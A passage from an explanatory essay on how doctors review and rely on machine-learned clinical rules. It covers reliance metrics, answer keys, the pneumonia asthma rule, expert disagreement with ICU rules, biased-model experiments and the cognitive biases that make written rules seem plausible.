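People correct some of their own mistakes when they look at a question twice, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this from the effect of the advice. A second look can also introduce mistakes. The physicians abandoned 23 correct answers, but the model's answer was wrong in only 17 of those cases. In the other six, a physician seems to have given up a correct answer that the model had just confirmed. A control group of physicians who answered twice without advice would show how common such changes are.

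### Which patients, and what to compare with

A random sample of patients shows how often advice matters in practice, but it contains few of the most important cases, those in which the physician is right and the model is wrong. In the dermatology experiment, these made up only 48 of 736 decisions. Researchers can include more cases with wrong advice, but doctors who catch several mistakes in a row may become warier than they would be at work.

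The choice of questions can also make the advice look better than it is. Chanda and colleagues drew their questions from the 2,207 (out of 4,855) for which the software had classed its search results as sufficient. That is reasonable for a study of citations, but the results apply only to such questions.

A random sample of patients can miss a whole leaf of a treatment rule. The 273 patients for whom the spleen rule recommends embolization because of a low shock index made up about 0.5% of the study's patients, so a surgeon who reviewed 20 random cases would probably not see one. She needs to see patients from every leaf, especially those who are close to a cut-off or for whom the rule departs from usual practice.

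Lamy and colleagues checked software that warns French doctors when a prescription for type 2 diabetes departs from the national guideline. An earlier test had used 796 handwritten cases. This time they ran the software on 147,680 combinations of a patient's condition, past treatment and proposed treatment, nearly all the possible ones. A learning algorithm turned the results into a tree that reproduced every one of them, and after some simplification the tree had 60 nodes. The two physicians could then review the software's behaviour by reading the tree instead of testing case by case. The method worked because the guideline relies on a few thresholds. Body mass index, for example, needed only two values. A rule with many continuous measurements would have far too many combinations to test this way.

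A review also needs something to compare the rule with. No group in the dermatology experiment answered the questions with a textbook or a search engine, so some of the improvement may have come from having something relevant to read. The choice of alternatives matters even more in a survey of ratings, as the neural network's 0.3 shows. The most useful comparison for a treatment rule is whatever doctors would use without it, such as the current guideline. Another is the same instruction for every patient, such as "add epinephrine", which had a slightly lower estimated mortality than the whole septic shock tree.

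### Counting changes of mind

Accuracy before and after advice is the obvious way to score an experiment in which doctors decide first. But the same change in accuracy can result from very different behaviour, because doctors may drop wrong decisions for right advice and also drop right decisions for wrong advice. Two shares keep these apart:

> share of correct advice adopted = cases in which the doctor switched to the advice ÷ all cases in which she was wrong and the advice was right
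>
> share of wrong advice resisted = cases in which the doctor kept her decision ÷ all cases in which she was right and the advice was wrong

Chanda and colleagues take both measures from Schemmer and colleagues and call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Under-reliance on the AI lowers the first, and over-reliance lowers the second. Someone who judged advice perfectly would score 100% on both.

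Suppose a doctor decides 100 cases, sees the advice and decides again:

| Doctor's first decision | Advice | Cases | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 40 | switches in 26 | 26 |
| right | wrong | 20 | holds firm in 8 | 8 |
| right | right | 25 | keeps her decision | 25 |
| wrong | wrong | 15 | stays wrong | 0 |

The physician was right in 45 cases at first and 59 at the end, a gain of 14 percentage points. She adopted 65% of the correct advice (26 of 40) and resisted 40% of the wrong advice (8 of 20). In the other 12 cases with wrong advice, she switched from the right treatment to a wrong one.

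Her judgement contributed little to the gain. When she disagreed with the advice, she switched to it in 65% of the cases where it was right and 60% of those where it was wrong, so she could hardly tell right advice from wrong. Her accuracy rose mainly because the advice was right in 40 of the 60 disagreements. The advice was right in 65 cases overall, and she would have done better to follow it every time.

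If the researchers had picked different cases, the same behaviour would have produced the opposite result. If the first two rows were swapped, she would be wrong and the advice right in 20 cases, and she would be right and the advice wrong in 40. With the same two shares, she would correct 13 mistakes and lose 24 correct decisions, and her accuracy would fall from 65% to 54%. Readers can therefore learn little about how doctors use advice from a change in accuracy unless they also know how often the advice was wrong.

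The physicians in the dermatology experiment did better than this imaginary doctor. They adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%), which means they followed wrong advice about 35% of the time. The rate of resisting wrong advice is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 51% to 78%. Fewer than a third of the 736 decisions counted towards either rate, because in the rest the physician and the model were both right or both wrong.

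### When the decision is a dose

A doctor choosing between tablets and a drip either follows the advice or doesn't, but with a dose she can go part of the way. Psychologists who study how people use advice measure this with the weight of advice:

> weight of advice = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans to give 10 units of insulin, sees a recommendation of 20 and settles on 14, the weight given to the advice is (14 − 10)/(20 − 10), or 0.4. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely.

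The measure is unreliable when the doctor's first dose is close to the recommended one. If the recommendation had been 11 units and the doctor had gone from 10 to 13, the weight would be 3. If her first dose had matched the recommendation exactly, the weight would be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Researchers usually cap extreme values and leave out undefined ones. An average can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 may come from doctors who all moved halfway to the recommended dose or from a group in which half adopted it and half kept their original dose.

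The weight of advice also doesn't show whether the doctor was right to change the dose. If the best dose for this patient was 12 units, the doctor's choice was two units too low before the advice and two units too high after it.

### Where the right answers come from

Researchers can calculate both reliance shares only if they know which advice was right. Exam questions have known answers because examiners choose questions that do, but people build treatment rules mostly for decisions that are still in doubt. Researchers scoring decisions about a treatment rule therefore need a substitute for a known answer.

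Many reviews use a guideline or the consensus of a group of experts as the standard. This works well for checking whether software does what a guideline requires. In the diabetes study, the two physicians found all of the guideline's recommendations in the tree and confirmed that the branches led to the prescribed treatments. They could answer with confidence because they were comparing two documents, not answering a question about patients. But if the guideline had been wrong about a drug, the tree would have repeated the error and still passed.

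A guideline is an even worse answer key for a rule that might improve on it. The spleen rule recommends embolization for some unstable patients for whom guidelines advise surgery. For these patients, a surgeon who follows the rule is scored as over-reliant if the key is the guideline, and a surgeon who rejects it is scored as under-reliant if the key is the estimated deaths from the trauma records. Either decision is therefore wrong under one of the two keys. A panel of experts doesn't solve this problem if its members learned from the same guideline.

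Researchers can also make some of the advice wrong on purpose, such as by recommending penicillin for a patient with a known allergy to it, so that they know which advice a doctor should reject. Lamy and colleagues did something similar by deleting rules from the diabetes software. They report that the resulting errors were clearly visible in the tree and that the experts found them, but they don't say how many errors they planted.

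Scoring reviewers on planted errors has a weakness, because the score depends on how obvious the errors are. Every doctor will catch a tenfold overdose. A missing recommendation is harder to see, but someone who goes through the guideline line by line will find it. However, a rule that is wrong because of confounding by indication can look sensible, such as "if the patient is over 70, give tablets". A panel that catches every planted error may still approve that rule. Planted errors also show only which advice is wrong, so researchers need other evidence that the remaining advice is right.

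A third possibility is to score doctors against outcomes estimated from data. Tschernutter and colleagues could not know the true value of their HIV rule because they were working with real patients, so they report estimates. By those estimates, the hyperbox rule did better than the decision tree that respondents had found clearer. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* that evaluations of this kind are sensitive to large departures from what the doctors in the data did, so a rule that mostly repeats current practice can be scored more reliably than one that would change it.

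Estimated outcomes can also repeat the fault the review was supposed to find. By the scores worked out earlier, a doctor who would have given patient A the drip made a mistake that would have left her outcome six days worse. But if she was sicker than her records show, a doctor who realised this gets no credit.

### Separating the text from the recommendation

Even with a good answer key, an experiment can't show whether the recommendation or its explanation changed a doctor's mind if every doctor sees both together. The dermatology experiment illustrates this problem. When the model was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the cited passages supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

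This is weaker evidence that citations can mislead doctors than it appears, because the physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. Those already inclined to switch may have rated the passages more generously. Harder questions could also have made physicians less sure of their own answers and less critical of the passages. Chanda and colleagues describe these estimates as imprecise and observational, and call for experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

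The simplest experiment of this kind has a two-by-two design. The researchers make the advice right or wrong, and they show it with or without an explanation. Each case appears in all four versions, but a given doctor sees only one of them, chosen at random. Here are some invented results, as the percentage of decisions in which doctors followed the advice:

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
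|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 60% | 75% |
| Advice wrong | 30% | 45% |

When doctors in this example see only the recommendation, they follow wrong advice half as often as right advice, so they have some ability to recognise wrong advice. Adding the explanation raises both rates by 15 points, which makes doctors more compliant but no better at telling right advice from wrong. A researcher who tested only right advice would see the increase from 60% to 75% and conclude that the explanation helped.

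If the explanation had instead lowered the share who followed wrong advice from 30% to 15%, it would have helped them to judge. The difference between its effects in the two rows captures this:

> (75 − 60) − (45 − 30) = 0 points in the first case
>
> (75 − 60) − (15 − 30) = 30 points in the second case

To see whether the advice helped, the researchers also need to know what doctors decide without it. They can add a fifth group that gets no advice, or have every doctor make a decision before seeing the advice.

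When the explanation is the treatment rule itself, one group of doctors would see only "give tablets", while the others would also see the sentence about patients over 70. To test wrong advice, the researchers have to write a false rule that is as short and fluent as the true one, or the doctors may respond to the clumsy wording. They also have to be sure that the advice is wrong, so they usually invent a patient with a clear reason against the treatment.

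Such an experiment takes far more decisions than most panels provide. Researchers need four times as many decisions to measure the difference between the two rows as they need to measure the average effect of the explanation with the same precision. Ten doctors with 20 cases each would give 50 decisions in each of the four cells. If about half of the decisions in each cell follow the advice, the 95% interval around the difference extends about 28 points either way, so the panel could barely detect even the 30-point effect in the second example. The true interval is probably wider, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

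## What a doctor's disagreement with a rule can reveal

The junior doctor who rejects the drip rule could be right or wrong, but a disagreement like hers has only a few possible causes, and further evidence can help tell them apart.

| Source of the disagreement | How it could happen with the drip rule | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding or another fault in the data | The sickest old people got the drip and stayed longest | The advantage of tablets shrinks among patients who were equally ill, or vanishes in a randomised trial |
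| The doctor knows something the records lack | Her patient is vomiting and can't keep a tablet down | The rule does badly for vomiting patients once someone records the vomiting |
| The pattern is real but new to medicine | Tablets get old people out of bed sooner, and nobody had noticed | The advantage holds in a randomised trial, and no earlier research had looked for it |
| The doctor is mistaken | She learned in training that old people need a drip | The advantage holds in a trial, and earlier research had already found it |

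Repeating the analysis at a second hospital may not expose a misleading rule. If doctors there also put the sickest old people on a drip, their records will produce the same rule. Trials can't settle every disputed rule, so it makes sense to ask the doctor first why she disagrees. If she says the patients on drips were sicker to begin with, someone can use recorded oxygen levels to compare patients who were equally ill.

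### The asthma rule

The best-known case of doctors catching a bad rule involves prediction rather than treatment. In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

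*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains where the rule came from. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana's slides (2017) add that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The rule was accurate as long as hospitals kept treating these patients as before. It was dangerous because the project wanted to use it to decide whom to admit. As an invented example, suppose that 6% of patients with asthma die in intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients, but that 20% of those with asthma would die if sent home. The records would show only the 6%, and if a hospital sent patients with asthma home because of that figure, 20% of them would die.

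The project's most accurate models were neural networks, whose reasoning nobody could read. On one dataset they scored 0.86 (where 0.5 is chance), against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each patient characteristic a fixed weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew how to remove the asthma error from a neural network, but they could not tell what other errors it contained. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma error too, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

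Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a score for each characteristic, and readers can view each score as a graph. Asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old method had not produced any rules about chest pain or heart disease, so doctors had nothing to object to. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but present this as something to investigate.

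### Why a subtler error would pass

The asthma rule was easy to catch because it was a single statement about one disease, every doctor knows that asthma is bad for the lungs, and anyone who worked in those hospitals could have said where asthma patients were sent. Some other faults are just as obvious. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted dying soon, and any doctor would know that the visit doesn't cause the death.

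The confounding was also strong enough to reverse the effect. In the model Caruana and colleagues used, adding 0.7 to a patient's score roughly doubles the odds of death. Suppose that asthma by itself adds 0.7. If intensive care lowers the score by 1.0, the model gives asthma a score of −0.3, and doctors protest. If intensive care lowers it by only 0.5, the model gives asthma a score of +0.2, which raises the odds of death by about a fifth instead of doubling them. Doctors expect a positive number, so they would probably approve it, and the hospital might send home some people with asthma who needed to be admitted.

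Confounding can also push a rule towards what doctors already believe. If a hospital gives a new drug mainly to fairly healthy patients, the drug will look effective in the records, and doctors who like the drug will see no reason to question a rule that recommends it.

Even when experts notice something odd, they can often easily think of a reason for it. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity and health insurance, and that the second may occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently. The risk also seems to fall after 100. They think this is probably a quirk of having so few patients that old, though they suggest in a footnote that some people may be genetically suited to old age.

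These are sensible guesses, and Caruana and colleagues say they can't yet tell which features of the graphs are real. They propose training the model on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. This would show whether the jump arose by chance, but a confounder would probably produce it again in the new sample.

### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019), Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues systematically used disagreement to look for faults. They too predicted deaths, among 24,508 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. Their algorithm built many decision trees, turned the paths through them into rules, and kept the 126 rules that helped most with prediction. Each rule defined a group of patients, such as those under 74 with a low coma score and certain blood results.

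For each of 126 rules, fifteen clinicians in San Francisco saw the typical values for the group of patients it covered next to those for all patients. They rated the group's risk of death on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". Rating all the rules took them 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds each. They did not see how many patients in each group had died, so they could not defer to the data.

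Gennatas and colleagues then ranked the rules from lowest risk to highest, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the actual death rate. The clinicians' largest overestimate was for a group that ranked 90th out of 126 by their ratings but 41st by death rate, a difference of 49 places. Overall, though, the clinicians judged risk well. When Gennatas and colleagues divided the rules into fifths by the clinicians' ratings, the death rate rose from each fifth to the next.

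The researchers looked closely at the twelve rules with the largest gaps, six in each direction. One concerned patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which normally means that a patient barely responds to anything. The clinicians rated this group as high risk, but its death rate was fairly low. Staff can't assess the responsiveness of patients with a breathing tube, and the database recorded the lowest possible score for all of them. Among patients who scored under 8, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. The clinicians had interpreted the score correctly, but in this database a low score could also mean that the patient had a breathing tube.

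Two other rules concerned patients with a high oxygen ratio, a sign of healthy lungs. The clinicians rated these groups as low risk, but more patients died than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of all patients, and the training data had the average, 332.6, in its place. The two rules applied only above about 337 and 342, so they excluded everyone with a filled-in value. Most patients with a measured ratio were on a breathing tube. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with only 4.6% of those without one. The algorithm was using the oxygen ratio as a sign that a patient had a tube.

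In six of the twelve cases, Gennatas and colleagues conclude that the clinicians had misjudged the risk. The clinicians underestimated how many patients would die in four groups with high blood levels of urea or bilirubin, which can indicate kidney or liver trouble. Earlier research had linked high levels of both to death, so this was probably a mistake. They overestimated the risk in the other two groups, which were elderly patients in otherwise fair condition. This is less clearly a mistake, because intensive care units may turn away the frailest people over 80, which would make old age look safer in the records than it is. The remaining three disagreements, about patients with low coma scores and slow heart rates, could be partly due to the same miscoded scores.

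The ratings alone would not have distinguished one kind of disagreement from another. Gennatas and colleagues wrote to the team that runs the database and used a later version to work out which patients had been intubated. They credit other researchers with pointing out the problem of the missing oxygen values. The clinicians helped by narrowing 126 rules down to a dozen worth investigating in this way.

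Gennatas and colleagues also tried leaving out the most disputed rules. This made predictions worse on other patients from the same data, but better on a recoded version of the data and on patients from later years. Some of the disputed rules had evidently worked only because of how the database recorded things at the time. But this filtering also removes correct rules that doctors don't believe, such as those about urea, and performance fell again when only the 53 least disputed rules were left.

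### When the fault is visible on the screen

The San Francisco clinicians gave their opinions without seeing the model's output. At work, a doctor usually sees that output while she is still deciding, and sometimes an explanation as well. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation helps doctors notice that a model is biased.

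In this study of diagnosis, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure. The vignettes included chest X-rays, and the clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After two vignettes without AI, each clinician saw three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another tended to predict heart failure in overweight patients, as a co-author told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

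About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap on the X-ray that marked the areas the model had used. For the biased models, these areas were irrelevant to the disease, such as body fat or bones with the low density typical of old age.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Accurate model, no explanation | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
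| Accurate model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heatmap improved accuracy by only 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. It may have helped somewhat or done harm, but even the top of that range is well short of the 11.3 points the clinicians had lost. Most of that loss came from diagnosing conditions the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the predictions.

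Later evidence on heatmaps is not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but that second gain was not statistically significant. The study did not test whether surgeons could spot a biased model, however.

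Doctors caught the asthma rule but missed the bones in the heatmap, probably in part because the rule took less interpretation. They only had to read a sentence to understand the rule. To use the heatmap, a clinician had to see that the bright areas were bone, realise that bone density reflects age, conclude that the model was judging by age, and then discount its prediction. The tasks also differed, since the people who read the asthma rule were deciding whether a model was safe to use, while the clinicians in the experiment were trying to diagnose a patient.

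The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about written rules. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" would be easier to understand than a heatmap but might not be easier to reject, since old people do get pneumonia more often and the reason sounds sensible.

### Testing doctors against a fixed strategy

*Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (Shahn and Stensrud, 2026) shows how to test whether doctors' choices do better on average than giving everyone the same treatment, which is a broader question than who was right about one patient. The test compares average outcomes in the same population if everyone is treated, if no one is, and if doctors decide as usual. A randomised trial can supply the first two averages, and ordinary records can supply the third.

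If usual care does better than both fixed strategies, doctors are choosing well, and following them is better than following the trial's average result. Shahn and Stensrud concentrate on the less comfortable case in which usual care is better than treating no one but worse than treating everyone. Suppose that 75% of patients recover if everyone is treated, 50% if no one is, and 55% under usual care, in which doctors treat one patient in ten. If the doctors had picked that tenth at random, recovery would have been 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 50, or 52.5%. Shahn and Stensrud call the difference *G*:

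> *G* = usual care − (share treated × result of treating all + share untreated × result of treating none)

Here *G* is 55 − 52.5, or 2.5 percentage points. It is positive, so the doctors must be choosing patients who benefit more than average, which means they know something useful. But they treat far too few patients, so their patients' recovery rate is 20 points lower than if they had treated everybody.

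Some individual doctors might still do better than treating everyone. To limit how many, Shahn and Stensrud assume that no doctor does worse than treating no one. If a share *s* of patients see a doctor whose choices are at least as good as treating everyone, average recovery under usual care must be at least 75*s* + 50(1 − *s*). But it is only 55, so:

> *s* ≤ (55 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 20%

At most one patient in five sees such a doctor, and the true share could be zero. The limit is much looser when the treatment makes little difference. In another of Shahn and Stensrud's examples, treating everyone is only 5 points better than treating no one, and usual care achieves 3 of those 5 points, so the limit is 60%.

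The examples use invented numbers, and the method needs some strong assumptions. One is that patients don't end up with particular doctors for reasons related to how those doctors treat. This fails if, for instance, the patients who would benefit most go to academic hospitals where doctors treat more aggressively. The method also covers only a single decision to treat or not, so it may miss a good doctor's skill in knowing when to wait.

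If a trial had tested a treatment rule, the same calculation would work for it, with "follow the rule" in place of "treat everyone". Without a trial, the rule's average result would be only an estimate from the same records, which may be confounded. The limit also doesn't apply to a single objection, because a doctor whose choices are worse than the rule overall can still be right that a vomiting patient shouldn't get tablets.

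### What Danish doctors knew about urinary infections

Some treatment decisions can later be checked against a test result. When a patient in Denmark has a suspected urinary tract infection, the family doctor can send a urine sample to a laboratory, but the result takes about three days, so she has to choose between prescribing an antibiotic immediately and waiting. Ribers and Ullrich (2024), in *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making*, used the laboratory results to compare doctors' choices with those of an algorithm in 48,406 consultations from 2011 and 2012.

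The algorithm predicted the risk of a bacterial infection from 1,557 pieces of information, including the patient's age, past prescriptions, education and the medical history of other people in the household. It did not have the patient's symptoms or the results of tests done in the clinic. It scored 0.72 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. No doctor saw its predictions. Ribers and Ullrich calculated what would have happened if it had made the decisions.

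The first policy let the algorithm make every prescribing decision. It prescribed an antibiotic whenever the predicted risk of bacterial infection was above 40.5%, a threshold that kept the number of infected patients treated immediately the same as under the doctors. This reversed 39.7% of the doctors' decisions. Antibiotic use rose by 7.1%, and prescriptions for patients without a bacterial infection rose by 17.9%.

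They then tried dividing the decisions between the algorithm and the doctors. The algorithm withheld antibiotics when the predicted risk was below 32% and prescribed them when it was above 60.1%. The doctors' decisions stood for the 52.8% of patients in between. This reversed only 15% of decisions. Antibiotic use fell by 8.1% and unnecessary prescriptions by 20.3%, again with the same number of infections treated.

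The reported counts are enough to work out who was right when the two disagreed. In each disagreement, one side wanted to prescribe and the other to wait, so exactly one of them matched the laboratory result. Full automation treated the same number of infections but added about 1,340 unnecessary prescriptions, so the doctors must have been right in about 1,340 more of the disagreements than the algorithm. The same reasoning for the divided version separates the patients with extreme predictions from those in the middle:

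| Predicted risk of infection | Disagreements | Doctor right | Algorithm right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 32% or above 60.1% | about 7,260 | 40% | 60% |
| In between | about 11,960 | 62% | 38% |
| All patients | about 19,220 | 53% | 47% |

A doctor who disagreed with the algorithm was therefore more likely to be right than wrong, but only when the algorithm's confidence was low. This standard is a little harsh on the doctors because it counts waiting as wrong whenever the patient turned out to have an infection, even though waiting can be reasonable when a doctor is in doubt.

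When predicted risk was in the middle range, the doctors seem to have had information that the algorithm lacked. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those who were given antibiotics had infections more often than those who were not. Ribers and Ullrich link this to quick tests in the clinic. Doctors used a urine dipstick in 72% of consultations and a microscope in 13%, and they tested most at medium risk, where their advantage over the algorithm was greatest.

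The doctors' judgement was much less reliable when it conflicted most with the predicted risk. Among patients who got an antibiotic, only 27 of the 100 with the lowest predicted risk had an infection. Among those who did not get one, 81 of the 100 with the highest predicted risk had an infection. The doctors must have had some reason for these decisions, perhaps a misleading dipstick result, since dipstick tests are often wrong.

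A doctor who reviews a treatment rule on paper can draw on her knowledge of medicine and of her hospital, such as where it sends people with asthma, but she has no patient to examine or dipstick to read. Much of what made the Danish doctors worth listening to would become available only later, when she has to decide whether to follow the rule for a particular patient.

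## How the form of a written rule sways its reader

Developers can usually write a treatment rule in several ways that fit the records equally well, and a doctor reading it on paper may believe one version and reject another.

Most of the direct evidence comes from five online experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues. They collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, paying seven cents per judgement. In the main task, participants saw two rules learned by an algorithm and chose the more plausible one. The rules were about road accidents, quality of life in cities, films and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers picked these subjects because most people would understand the rules but could not reliably tell whether they were true. A doctor reading a treatment rule is in a similar position, because she can't see how patients would have fared under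 other treatments, but she knows far more about a disease such as pneumonia than most people know about mushrooms.

### Longer rules

Suppose that every patient over 70 in the records had a cough and a fever. These two rules would then fit the records equally well:

> If the patient is over 70, give antibiotics as tablets. Otherwise, give them through a drip.

> If the patient is over 70, has a cough and has a temperature above 38 °C, give antibiotics as tablets. Otherwise, give them through a drip.

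The second rule seems more carefully thought out, but its extra conditions made no difference for any patient in the records. They would matter for a new 80-year-old patient without a fever, who would get a drip even though nothing in the records supports giving one.

In their first experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues used 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that covered about the same number of cases. The correlations below range from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people tended to find longer rules more plausible.

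| Subject of the rules | All participants | Participants who passed a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Road accidents | 0.05 | – |
| Films | −0.01 | – |

Only the figures for mushrooms and the 0.20 for cities are statistically significant. So people sometimes preferred longer rules, and they did not clearly prefer shorter ones in any subject.

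One proposed cause is the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman told participants about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of participants chose it.

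The comparison with rules is imperfect, however, because an extra condition in an "if" clause narrows the group of patients, and tablets may well work better in the narrower group. A reader who prefers the longer rule may assume that the developers added the conditions because they helped, which is reasonable but false in this example.

Another possible cause is that readers misread the word "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, most of the guests are one or the other, so a reader might think that "over 70 and feverish" covers anyone who is either. The right-hand column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which participants first had to spot rules whose conditions could not all be true at once. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms. But 44% of people failed the entry quiz for mushrooms, compared with 13% in the first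 experiment, so the change may partly reflect who remained after the quiz.

Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. The experts preferred explanations that gave a weight to every characteristic of the patient. In a 2003 study by Gamberger and Lavrač, medical experts found rules more plausible when the researchers listed "supporting factors" beside them. These are characteristics that are unusually common or rare in the group the rule covers but are not part of the rule. Developers can therefore make a rule more convincing without changing anyone's treatment.

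Knowledge of the subject may strengthen the preference for larger models. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject and smaller ones easier when they didn't. A doctor might therefore prefer the four-leaf septic shock tree to the rule "add epinephrine", even though the tree's splits did not lower estimated mortality.

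### Familiar conditions

People who recognise only one of two things often assume that it scores higher on whatever they are judging. Asked whether Hong Kong or Chongqing is larger, many Westerners pick Hong Kong, though Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. Psychologists call this the recognition heuristic. It could affect how a doctor reads these two rules:

> If the patient is over 70, give tablets. Otherwise, give a drip.

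> If the patient's cystatin C is above 1.2 mg/L, give tablets. Otherwise, give a drip.

A treatment rule might select patients by age or by their level of cystatin C, a blood protein that tends to rise as the kidneys age. Even if both conditions picked out the same patients in the records, many doctors would probably be more comfortable with the one based on age, because they use age every day.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this idea indirectly by measuring how central each condition's Wikipedia article was in the network of links between articles. They found no clear relation between centrality and plausibility. But centrality is a rough guide to what a particular person recognises, so the result is weak evidence for or against the idea.

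The researchers got a clearer result for how relevant a condition seemed. Other participants rated how strongly each condition would influence the outcome. For the rules about cities, these ratings had a correlation of 0.29 with plausibility when averaged over the whole rule, and 0.31 when the researchers used only the most relevant condition. A rule may need just one condition that looks important to seem plausible. In "If the patient is over 70 and breathing comfortably, give tablets", breathing comfortably is a good reason for tablets, and a doctor who agrees with that part may not question the age.

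Readers also seem to prefer rules whose conditions are related in meaning. In earlier work by the same group, many people trusted a rule about city life more when it combined "European capital of culture" with many book publishers than with many airlines. Members of the group later changed a learning algorithm to favour related conditions, with little loss of accuracy. This makes rules more pleasant to read, but a reviewer's approval is then weaker evidence that a rule is sound, as it was with the heart valve tree.

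### Rules that point the expected way

Suppose now that all patients over 70 in the records had an oxygen saturation between 93% and 97%. Two rules with opposite directions would fit them equally well:

> If the patient is over 70 and oxygen saturation is 93% or higher, give tablets. Otherwise, give a drip.

> If the patient is over 70 and oxygen saturation is 97% or lower, give tablets. Otherwise, give a drip.

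The first rule reserves tablets for older patients who have enough oxygen, while the second gives them to those who have less, which any doctor would consider backwards. Confirmation bias would lead a doctor to prefer the first rule, and in this case she would be right. A new 80-year-old patient with an oxygen saturation of 85% is dangerously ill and would get a drip under the first rule but tablets under the second.

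Developers can build this preference into the algorithm with a monotonicity constraint, which lets a condition count only in the direction consistent with medical knowledge. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, generated rules with and without such constraints from two data sets, one on screening for dementia and one on the risk of intellectual disability. On average, experts said they would be more willing to use the constrained rules in practice, and these rules were at least as accurate as the others.

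This result comes from medical experts, so it is more relevant to physician review than the film and mushroom ratings. But it concerns screening and risk, and it measures willingness to use a rule rather than actual use. The constrained rules were no less accurate, so the experts lost no accuracy by preferring them, but that may not be true when a treatment rule reflects a new finding.

A constraint can also hide a fault. If the pneumonia researchers had allowed asthma only to raise the predicted risk, doctors would never have seen the rule that alerted them to the problem. The model would probably still have underestimated asthma patients' risk.

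People also tend to test a rule by looking for cases that fit it. Kliegr and colleagues describe a classic task in which the psychologist Wason gave participants the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule was that the numbers go up. Many people struggled to find it, presumably because they proposed sequences that fitted their first guess instead of ones that might refute it. A geriatrician who likes the drip rule might likewise remember her older patients who did well on tablets and not try to recall those who did badly.

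### Exact numbers and small samples

For the four imaginary patients from earlier, any age between 51 and 77 would have worked as a cut-off. The developers could have written either of these:

> If the patient is over 70, give tablets. Otherwise, give a drip.

> If the patient is over 68.3, give tablets. Otherwise, give a drip.

The second cut-off rests on the same four people, although its decimal makes it look measured. A reader impressed by the decimal would be showing something like insensitivity to sample size, the tendency to notice how strong evidence looks and neglect how much of it there is. This is only a guess, since none of the five experiments varied the precision of the cut-offs. Doctors might equally distrust 68.3 because guidelines mostly use round numbers.

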